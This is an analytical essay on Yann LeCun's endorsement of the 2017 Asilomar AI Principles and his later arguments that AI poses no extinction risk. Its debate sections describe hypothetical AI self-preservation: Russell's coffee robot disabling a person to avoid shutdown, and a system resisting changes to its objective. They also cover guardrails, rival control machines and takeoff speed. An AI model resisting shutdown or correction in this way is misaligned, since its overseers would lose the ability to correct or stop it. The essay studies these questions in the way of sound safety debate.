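# Yann LeCun's signature on the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and his later dismissal of extinction risk

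## What LeCun said and signed in 2017

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who helped develop neural networks, the technique behind most of today's AI. He was the founding director of Facebook's AI research lab from 2013 to 2017 and then chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, until 2025. Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*, lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded, and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. LeCun did not sign it, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

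LeCun has become the best-known AI scientist to reject the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and in October 2026 he still said the prospect did not worry him. Yet his name is on the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 short statements on AI research, ethics and long-term risk. One calls for planning against "existential risks" from AI, and another for strict controls on AI that improves itself. LeCun spoke at the January 2017 conference that produced the list. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm.

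Several terms are central to the dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement, one imagined route to superintelligence, is a process in which an AI system improves itself, or builds better successors, which then do the same. A system's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to maximise or minimise. Value alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values.

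### Before the conference

LeCun's side of the argument goes back at least to 2014. On 19 November that year, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hosted Elon Musk, two researchers from the new AI lab and two other executives for dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Musk had been warning in public that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the Facebook group tried to change his mind. In the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Metz (2018) quotes LeCun's recollection that Musk told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Metz does not record which arguments LeCun made, so the dinner is better evidence of Facebook's position than of his own reasoning.

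Less than two months later, LeCun signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January 2015. The signatories argued that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial, as well as more capable. The institute lists LeCun among the signatories as head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

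A sceptic about extinction could sign the 2015 letter without much discomfort. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was president of the Future of Life Institute, later wrote in the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) that the letter "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial, whereas the Asilomar list "had real teeth" because it named superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and existential risk. The difference in wording is real, though Tegmark had an interest in making the second document sound like a breakthrough.

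LeCun also tended to doubt sudden leaps in what AI could do. In January 2016 he said that a machine able to beat a professional at the board game Go was unlikely to exist yet. Two weeks later, as Metz recounts, Google's DeepMind lab unveiled AlphaGo, which had already beaten the European champion five games to none. LeCun's mistake, a fairly common one among top researchers at the time, was about the state of the art, not about what AI could ever do.

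### The conference of January 2017

The conference, Beneficial AI 2017, ran from 5 to 8 January at Asilomar, on the California coast, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their work. It followed a two-day workshop for researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute. The institute put attendance at the conference at 146. Attendees included Elon Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to start the public argument about AI risk.

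*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the full programme. LeCun spoke on the morning of Saturday 7 January, after Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ray Kurzweil of Google. The session covered whether, when and how human-level AI would be created, which obstacles remained, and how to make future systems robust enough to do what people want. LeCun then joined Hassabis, Bengio and five others for a panel on the same questions.

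LeCun was on neither panel in the afternoon session, "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" The main panel had nine people, including Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Asked in turn whether superintelligence was possible, each said yes until Musk, who said "No" and got a laugh because everyone knew his view. LeCun's absence probably means little, since Bengio was not on the afternoon panels either, but it meant that LeCun did not answer the conference's most direct public question about superintelligence.

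There is also little hope of recovering what he said in the corridors or the breakout groups. The conference had a confidentiality understanding, which Conn calls a "FrieNDA", and the institute posted slides and videos only where the speaker approved. The Slate Star Codex blogger, who attended, explained in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that the policy discouraged any blow-by-blow account of who said what. The participants' survey on the draft principles doesn't help either. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants. With 146 people voting, as many as 14 could have dissented on any one principle, and there is no published record of who they were.

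### "A Path to AI"

LeCun's public slides are the best evidence of what he thought about AI and human values that month. *A Path to AI* opens with the question of how machines can be "intelligent and beneficial", but most of the talk is about making them intelligent.

LeCun divided an AI system into a few parts. Perception estimates the state of the world, and the agent uses that estimate to predict, plan and reason. The objective measures how well things are going for the agent. LeCun called this the agent's "happiness", though in his diagrams it is a cost, and the agent tries to minimize the expected cost over the long term. The objective also "drives the system to do what we want", so any control people have over the system's aims comes through the objective.

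The agent simulates actions before choosing one. The actor module proposes an action, the world model (an internal simulator) predicts what the agent would then perceive, and the critic module predicts the cost. The agent can chain several of these steps to look further ahead, and it takes the course with the lowest predicted cost. None of this was new in principle, and LeCun credited earlier work in control engineering and a 1991 design by Richard Sutton whose motto was "try things in your head before acting".

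LeCun said machines lacked a good world model. His example was a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or too small. People know at once which object "it" refers to in each case because they know how trophies and suitcases behave. He thought machines would have to get that common sense by watching the world and learning to predict it.

He backed this with a rough count of how much information each kind of learning supplies:

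- Reinforcement learning, where the machine gets an occasional reward, gives a few bits per trial.
- Supervised learning, where people label the examples, gives between 10 and 10,000 bits.
- Predictive learning, where the machine guesses any part of its input from the rest, such as the next frames of a video, gives millions of bits, though unreliable ones.

He drew these as a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry, supervised learning as the icing and prediction as the sponge. Prediction is hard because the future is uncertain. A naive system asked for the next frames of a video averages all the plausible futures and produces a blur. LeCun's group was getting sharper results by training two networks against each other, one to generate predictions and the other to distinguish them from real footage. But he wrote that "we are far from a complete solution", so on this account human-level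 AI still lacked prediction, its largest component.

The last two slides cover "beneficial". Under the heading "Aligning the Objective with Human Values", LeCun split the objective into two parts. The first is a "hardwired, immutable 'safeguard' objective", which he suggested calling the instinct. The second is trainable and estimates what the system's human trainers value. Beside this he added in brackets that he was agreeing with Russell "for once".

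The second component uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's objective from their behaviour, because people can't write down everything they care about. The trainable objective learns to distinguish the trainer's actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to act so that the objective gives it a low cost. If training succeeds, the agent behaves as the trainer would, and the learned objective can be used in place of the trainer's own.

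LeCun's aside about Russell was a joke, but it also expressed agreement with Russell's method, and "for once" implies that they disagreed about much else. Russell had worked on learning human values from behaviour, and had given a talk on value learning at the workshop three days earlier. He had also co-written a November 2016 article called "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". LeCun's slides do not mention existential risk or superintelligence. He also did not say what the safeguard would contain, or how its designers would know that it covered enough. Still, he treated aligning an AI's objective with human values as a real design problem whose solution needed both a fixed part and a learned part.

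### The signature

The institute published the principles on Monday 30 January 2017, according to Cuthbertson's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (2017). The clearest evidence that LeCun signed is the Irish Times article *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code*. Written soon after the conference, it lists "Prof Yann LeCun, director of AI research at Facebook" among the endorsers, along with Hawking, Musk, Kurzweil and Hassabis.

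The Future of Life Institute's own publicity is consistent with this but less specific. *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) includes "AI research leaders" at Facebook among the endorsers, but LeCun is not one of the eleven signatories it names. He ran Facebook's lab when the list came out, so the description fits him better than anyone else, though it could also cover other senior people there. Together with the newspaper report, it makes a good case that he signed.

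The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has a single form for signing the whole list, with no way to endorse some principles and decline others. LeCun's signature therefore covers the five long-term principles as well as those on privacy and research funding. It is less clear how much a signature meant. The institute, quoted by Inverse at the time, said the list "was signed by those wishing to associate their name" with it and was "open to differing interpretations".

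Published signature totals differ, mostly because people kept signing. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported over 1,500 signatures on 31 January 2017, the day after the principles were published. Soon afterward, Inverse reported 892 AI and robotics researchers and 1,445 others. *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) reported that over 1,200 researchers and 2,500 others had signed by the end of the year.

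The institute's page now shows two totals, 5,720 at the top and 1,200 researchers plus 2,342 others further down. The second is evidently left over from 2017. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution of the California legislature, breaks the 5,720 down into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

The same page carries the date 11 August 2017, months after the conference, but this is almost certainly the date of the web page rather than of LeCun's signature. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* dates the letter that LeCun signed in January 2015 to 28 October 2015, and dates a letter on nuclear weapons that the institute took to the United Nations in March 2017 to June 2018.

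### What he said afterwards

Around this time, LeCun gave his views on AI takeover to a reporter backstage at the Future Labs AI Summit in New York. The interview, Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, is undated, but Axios launched in January 2017, and the article describes LeCun as head of Facebook's AI lab, a post he gave up around the turn of 2018. So he gave the interview within about a year of the Asilomar conference.

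The interviewer summarised LeCun's talk at the summit as telling people not to worry about machines taking over, because that worry assumes computers will have human failings such as greed, or violence when threatened. The interviewer then gave him an example of a bot that could do harm without any such failing, by doing exactly what its programmer asked. If a hedge fund programmed the bot to maximise returns, it might work out that the best way was to buy a lot of food and destroy the rest of the world's supply.

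LeCun answered that most companies work for neither good nor evil but just maximise profits, and that society has rules and laws to stop the economy "from going haywire". He expected rules and laws to do the same for AI. Learning to build safe AI systems would take time, he said, as it had with aeroplanes that don't crash, but the work was worth doing for reliability and "not because they're going to take over the world". He also pointed to the Partnership on AI, a forum he had helped to found, where companies and groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union could discuss how to deploy AI safely and without bias.

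This answer is slightly odd given the slides LeCun had shown at Asilomar. A bot that starves the world to please its investors has a badly specified objective, and at Asilomar he had proposed addressing that problem inside the machine, with a hardwired safeguard and a learned estimate of what people value. He did not mention this proposal to Axios and instead suggested controlling the machine from outside, by law.

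Meanwhile the quarrel between LeCun's employer, Zuckerberg, and Musk had become public. In July 2017 Zuckerberg called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible" in a live video, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". In his June 2018 account of the feud, Metz placed LeCun at both the 2014 dinner and the Asilomar meeting, but neither he nor Axios mentioned the principles. No known public statement by LeCun explains why he signed them.

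## What a signature on the principles commits a person to

People who signed the Asilomar AI Principles signed all 23 at once, although the principles differ considerably in what they require. The organisers had also looked for wording that almost nobody at the conference would oppose, which affects how much anyone can infer from a signature.

### How the list was made

The Future of Life Institute started from existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how people should manage it. Its staff looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a draft set of principles. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions and revised the draft heavily. Small groups at Asilomar then discussed it and proposed several new principles, and sometimes competing versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for each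 version of each principle, and the organisers kept only those with at least 90% support.

The discussions varied from table to table. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled the lunchtime reaction to most of the principles as "well of course this sounds good". Scott Alexander, the Slate Star Codex blogger, found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses debate generic platitudes", though he heard that people at other tables had nearly come to blows.

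The 90% rule applied to each principle separately, so it doesn't show that 90% of participants accepted all of them. Up to 14 people could have opposed each principle. If a different 14 had opposed each of the five long-term principles, numbers 19 to 23, then 70 people, nearly half the participants, would have opposed one of the five. The real figure was probably much lower, because someone who disliked one long-term principle would tend to dislike others too. The result also doesn't show how LeCun or anyone else voted on any principle.

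### Principles 19 and 20

Under Principle 19, "Capability Caution", people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. A person can follow this rule and still think superintelligence is unlikely or centuries away, but can't treat it as settled that machines will never get past a certain level. The text doesn't define a "strong" assumption. It also covers AI in general, so someone who thinks one particular technique has a limit doesn't obviously break the rule.

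Some readers took more from the principle than this. Conn (2017), writing for the institute in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, took the principle to mean that it is "safer to assume that there are no upper limits", which is itself a strong assumption about upper limits. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, thought principles 19 and 20 described AI's "unlimited potential". Selman stayed closer to the text and thought it was as wrong to assume that people will build superhuman AI as to assume that they can't. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research, agreed with the principle because he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, a reason unrelated to danger.

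Principle 20, "Importance", combines a factual claim that advanced AI "could" bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" with a duty to plan for that change and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". People with very different expectations of AI could agree to this, because it doesn't require them to think the change is likely or harmful. In Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017), Banavar strongly supported the principle because he expected people working with AI to solve big problems in health, education and the environment, though he thought autonomous AI was "too far out". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought that human-level AI would be the most important event in human history and that nobody could over-prepare for it.

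Principle 20 does not imply a policy without further premises. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter quoted principle 20 in support, as Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong*. But its argument also depended on the claims that laboratories were not planning carefully enough and that a pause would help, and signing the principles in 2017 did not commit a person to either claim.

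### Principle 21 in numbers

Principle 21, "Risks", is the one that mentions extinction most directly, since existential risks include it. It covers all risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and requires "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. About 8 billion people are alive, so if one counts only their deaths, the expected impact of extinction is as follows:

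| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 |
| Zero | None |

The principle therefore commits even signatories who doubt the danger, though to less effort than those who fear it. If effort should be proportional to expected deaths, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% should support a hundredth as much effort as someone who puts it at 10%. Only a person who thinks the chance is effectively zero can sign without committing to any work on extinction risk. Selman took much the same view. He was "quite certain it's not zero" and thought even a small probability deserved serious work, though by a group of specialists rather than by everyone.

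Someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero would still have to plan for catastrophes that humanity would survive. A 1% chance of an AI disaster that would cause ten million deaths comes to 100,000 expected deaths, more than from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Such a disaster might not require very intelligent machines. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, pointed out that Knight Capital's trading system was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, yet it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. He worried about the power people give to a system and how well they constrain it.

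The calculation is less firm than the table suggests. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he agreed with the principle in general but worried about the word "commensurate". It might refer to the probability, the damage or the two multiplied together. With a huge harm and a tiny probability, he said, the large numbers "might break the math". His example was a chance of 0.000001%. On the count used above, this gives 80 expected deaths, so the calculation still works. The large numbers become a problem if one also counts people who might have lived later. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, the same chance gives an expected loss of a million lives. The principle doesn't specify which lives to count, so a signer can use either count.

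Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, thought the formula was wrong as well as vague. He told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that attention should depend on how much good it would do, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more work than a larger one that they can't. He also listed two claims missing from the principle. One was that people should avoid actions with appreciable existential risk whenever possible. The other was that many ways of designing superhuman AI, including the default ones, carry such a risk. People who reject both claims can therefore still sign principle 21.

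### Principles 22 and 23

Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", applies only if people design AI systems to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to a rapid increase in quality or quantity. Those systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". A person who thinks that nobody will ever build such a system can agree to this without committing to anything in practice. Agreeing is harder for someone who expects people to build self-improving AI and thinks ordinary engineering care will be enough, because the principle requires "strict" measures.

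The words "designed to" exclude a system that starts to improve itself without anyone having planned it. But the condition would cover even an unintelligent program that copies itself very fast, so the principle can apply in a world without superintelligence. The wording doesn't specify what the measures would be or who would impose them.

Under Principle 23, "Common Good", people should develop superintelligence "only" in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", and for all of humanity "rather than one state or organization". A signer need not think superintelligence is possible, or that anyone should build it. Lin called the principle "good" but "broad", and said the challenge would be to find a common set of values.

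Writing for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) doubted that a set of widely shared ideals exists. In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, they noted that getting rich is a widespread ideal in parts of the world, and that a woman's right to an abortion and the protection of unborn life each have over a billion supporters. They also asked why people should permit superintelligence at all. The Future of Life Institute has since moved towards that view, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The proposed ban goes well beyond principle 23, and a 2017 signature can't count as support for it.

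### What people meant by signing

A signature might mean that a person accepted every item as written, thought the list good on balance, or only wished the people working on AI safety well and wanted to be seen with them. The signing form doesn't distinguish between these meanings, and the institute allowed for differing interpretations.

Weld's signature is the best test case because he explained it at length. He was in some ways close to LeCun, whose conference talk he called a highlight. He told the institute that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing because he had concerns about the wording of many principles and thought some mattered much more than others. He supported the list on balance and signed because he thought its spirit was right.

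When asked about individual principles, though, Weld accepted the long-term ones he discussed. Of principle 19 he said "I agree!", and of principle 21, "How could I disagree?" But he objected to what he thought they implied. He read principle 19 as suggesting that superhuman general AI was coming very soon, and principle 21 as assuming that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk. He called the worry about imminent superintelligence "a distraction" from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI, though he said he applauded support for long-term research. So a well-informed signer could accept both principles as worded and still think that people should spend little time on extinction.

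Others had milder reservations. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said the list wasn't perfect and was probably too long (Conn, 2017, *Toby Walsh Interview*). He thought principle 20 was true of any groundbreaking technology, including the steam engine and fire. Lin signed because he saw the list as a "meta-analysis" of earlier sets of principles, though he thought it still needed to be made clearer.

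Alexander's notes are better evidence that people signed out of goodwill. He described the conference partly as a "coming-out party" for AI safety research, which some researchers had been studying in secret for fear of what colleagues would think. Prominent AI researchers who were publicly sceptical of superintelligence watched other prominent people win applause for calling for an end to the taboo. In his view this created common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was writing, with some humour, about the mood of the whole meeting rather than the vote on the principles, but that mood would have made it easy to sign as a friendly gesture. His account can't show that any particular person did so, and a signer who disagreed with an item was free to say so afterwards, as Weld did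 about its implications.

### The complaint that the list is vague

Critics have attacked the principles both for being too weak and for taking superintelligence too seriously. Bartosch and colleagues, who found them too weak, called the list an excellent starting point for discussion but said it was full of undefined terms, such as "commensurate". They objected that the "efforts" in principle 21 could be in proportion to the risk and still fail. They thought the wording of principle 22 suited its subject better, but complained that it left no room for an outright ban. The organisers had required 90% agreement before adopting a principle that restrained AI. Bartosch and colleagues argued that a cautious society would instead require 90% approval before developing the technology.

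Blue and Hogan also called the principles vague and inconsistent, but their main charge was that the list served the people behind it. They argued that it promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral aim, and distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. They wrote that it also helped industry keep control of the rules, while the public had no say in the agenda. They put attendance at over 1,000, but the institute's figure is 146, which strengthens their point about the public's exclusion.

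None of the five long-term principles contains a prediction that AI will become superintelligent, but Blue and Hogan also held that the principles rest on that assumption. If they were right, a sceptic who signed would have endorsed a claim they didn't believe. Their reading has some support, since Weld had sensed a similar message and five long-term principles out of 23 give the subject a lot of prominence.

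Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute, answered the charge of vagueness by telling Gizmodo that the loose phrase "beneficial intelligence" in principle 1 was a strength at that early stage: "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". Lin said the conference was trying to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity", and that norms can change behaviour even without legal force. As an example, he said the United States had not signed the treaty against anti-personnel landmines but still abided by it.

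The principles probably had to be worded broadly to win broad support. Tegmark thought the list "had real teeth" because it named existential risk. Soares wanted a version of principle 21 with "more teeth". He proposed saying that machines that match people at learning and planning across many areas pose "enormous global accident risks" if their developers mishandle them. Weld had been uneasy about even a hint of this, and it is hard to imagine him being "happy to endorse" a plain statement of it.

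## LeCun's argument that AI will not cause human extinction

LeCun has made his case in pieces, in articles, lectures, interviews and long social media threads, usually in reply to somebody. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.
2. People who build powerful AI will build safeguards into its objective.
3. AI will improve gradually, so people will have time to correct mistakes.
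4. Today's language models won't lead to human-level AI, so the debate is premature.
5. If a system turns out to be unsafe, nobody will deploy it.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day match humans in every domain. He expects people to direct them anyway. Even if AI systems become better scientists than humans, he said, "we will still be their boss".

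### Intelligence and dominance

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the first premise in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people connect intelligence with dominance because humans descend from violent primates who used intelligence to gain social rank. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence evolved to serve it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct. Female orangutans are clever but don't seek dominance, while male elephants fight for it. LeCun and Zador took this as a sign that the drive has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

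The standard objection is that a machine can cause trouble without instincts. An instrumental goal is one a system pursues because it helps with its main objective. Staying switched on and having more power help with almost any objective. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied with a toy example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

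Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and the person has a probability p of switching it off first. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even at one in a million. Russell's point was that the robot would press the button even though nobody had given it any hatred or wish for power.

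Zador objected that people might retaliate. If attacking the person has a probability q of ruining the mission, it helps the robot only when p is greater than q. This is a reasonable point about weak robots, but q shrinks as a robot gets better at attacking. Russell answered that disabling the person was still optimal in the problem he had defined.

LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well, and gave five replies:

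- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.
- Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack it physically. A virus has far less intelligence than a person but can still kill one.
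- A second machine built only to neutralise the rogue one would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun's point about finished tasks is the weakest. The robot has a reason to disable the person before it delivers the coffee, and many useful jobs, such as managing investments, never finish. His idea of a defensive machine is more interesting, but that machine would itself have to be safe and have as much computing power as its opponent. LeCun compared such machines to police with jurisdiction only over other AI systems. Russell found Zador's similar idea of "protector robots" "frankly terrifying".

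LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. If they weren't, he reasoned, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. Orangutans do show that a fairly intelligent mind can exist without seeking power, but they are poor evidence about a machine that maximises a fixed objective, because they don't maximise one. And if the coffee robot needs a safeguard to stop it from pressing the button, then lacking a survival instinct is not enough to make it safe, and LeCun's argument depends mostly on the safeguards.

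### Brakes

LeCun compared Russell's worry to the worry that cars without brakes will kill people: "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He is right in the coffee example. If disabling a person carries a penalty of 1,000, the robot will never press the button, because it can't gain more than 1 by doing so.

His proposed design grew out of his Asilomar slides. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* kept the slides' hardwired and trainable parts and their method of choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost. In 2024 lectures, he called this design "objective-driven AI" and included guardrail objectives alongside the task objective. An objective-driven system would check every plan against the guardrails before acting, whereas a chatbot's training only makes bad answers less likely.

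This is an advantage only if the designers write guardrails against the harms that matter and the world model predicts those harms. LeCun agreed in 2019 that designing good objectives is hard, but he thought it would be much easier for machines than for people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, while laws and education can only influence a person from outside.

LeCun gave Facebook as an example of correction, saying it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this supported his own argument. He said that Facebook's platform was not very intelligent but reached billions of people, "and yet they put the wrong objective function into it". He thought it was lucky that the company could reset it.

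LeCun found the story unremarkable because bad side effects emerge and people take measures against them. He suggested that he and Russell agreed on a good deal, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective.

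The coffee robot example suggests how the "somehow" could happen. A system that judges plans by its present objective will usually expect to do worse by that objective if someone changes the objective. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, just as it has a reason to resist being switched off. LeCun could add a guardrail against resisting, which might work, but it would have to work before people could rely on correcting the other guardrails. Russell preferred to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it avoids tampering with things whose value is unclear.

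Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the thread, worried that a very intelligent system could foil people's attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that people could then build an equally powerful AI to set the objective, like the judging network in the paired training he had described at Asilomar. Bengio answered that such networks tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed one doesn't work. Even so, he was more hopeful than Russell about teaching values to machines, though he thought a lot of research remained.

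### Time to react

People could not fix an AI's objectives as problems appear if there were a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that is too fast for them to react to. LeCun called a hard takeoff "utterly impossible" in an April 2023 argument on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

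LeCun also argued that societies already use law to control superhuman entities, namely corporations. Yudkowsky replied that people's intelligence doesn't add up well. He said that all of Meta's employees together might not surpass the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance, and that Garry Kasparov once beat a team of players from around the world at chess. These examples make a company a doubtful model for a machine cleverer than any of its overseers, though they don't settle how powerful a group can be, since adding people helps much more with building cars than with playing chess. Control of corporations also has a mixed history. The British East India Company, for example, raised armies and ruled much of India. LeCun himself wrote in 2019 that efforts to correct companies and governments occasionally fail, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI.

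LeCun's case for gradual progress rests mostly on how technology normally develops. At a forum in Seoul on 12 October 2026, covered by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that AI evolves step by step across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He often compares AI to aviation, and in 2019 he pointed out that early jetliners lost their wings. Engineers were able to learn from those crashes because each one left nearly all of humanity alive.

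"Utterly impossible" is a much stronger claim than this evidence supports, and it does not address slower takeoffs. Facebook's corrections came years apart, so a takeoff lasting several months could still happen too fast for that kind of correction. LeCun's argument requires AI progress to be slow compared with how quickly institutions notice and fix mistakes, and ruling out an overnight jump does not establish that.

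### Are language models a dead end?

In 2019 LeCun wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". He said that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without using the objective again.

Language models have improved greatly since then, and he has spent much of his time arguing that they are the wrong route. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he still considered them a dead end in July 2026. On 30 November, Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported that he thought training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence.

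One of his arguments is a calculation from a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 20 trillion bytes at two bytes per token. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day, taking in 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, has received more than 1,000 trillion bytes, at least 50 times as much. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* includes a check of these numbers. With a lower estimate for the optic nerve, about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received only roughly eight times as much data as the model, and the video probably contains far less useful information than raw data.

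LeCun also told Manyika that language models lack a world model with which to plan in unfamiliar situations, and that training them on experts' answers can never cover every unusual question. He thinks an intelligent machine should search for a solution in an abstract representation of the problem, rather than just produce the next token as a pure language model does.

By late 2026, though, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and agents were carrying out long software tasks with little help. LeCun allowed for this in Seoul, where he said that current AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development, which are two large exceptions. The conversation with Manyika suggests that he makes them because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a system can rate its own attempts and learn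 from them. He also said that systems which generate many candidate answers and search among them are "no longer pure LLMs". He may well be right about text alone, but that is not much comfort, since companies are not restricted to text.

Another difficulty for LeCun's argument is the kind of AI he is trying to build. He left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs because he thinks they can succeed where language models fail. If he is right, the result will be a machine that plans its actions to minimise a cost function. Such a machine would be much closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is.

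The question of timing also came up at the Munk Debate in June 2023, where LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark over whether AI research posed an existential threat. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on the event, notes that LeCun thought research such as his own could overcome the limits of language models, while Mitchell expected his programme to fail too. It argues that none of this bore on the motion, because if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an "existential threat". The analogy works against the claim that there is no threat, but less well against LeCun's claim that the debate is premature, because astronomers can calculate a meteor's path, while nobody in 2019 knew what an autonomous AI would look like. That reason for waiting is weaker now that companies are running AI agents.

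### Would anyone deploy an unsafe system?

LeCun's fallback argument is that people can decline to build or deploy AI they can't make safe. In April 2023 he wrote that, at worst, researchers wouldn't find a way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". That June he told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it."

People objected to this idea in the 2019 thread, before LeCun had put it so bluntly. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute wrote that there were strong pressures to make money from AI before it was safe enough. Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no one would release dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. The commercial pressure has grown since. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes AI companies as under pressure from investors to build fast, with competitors in China and the United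 States doing the same.

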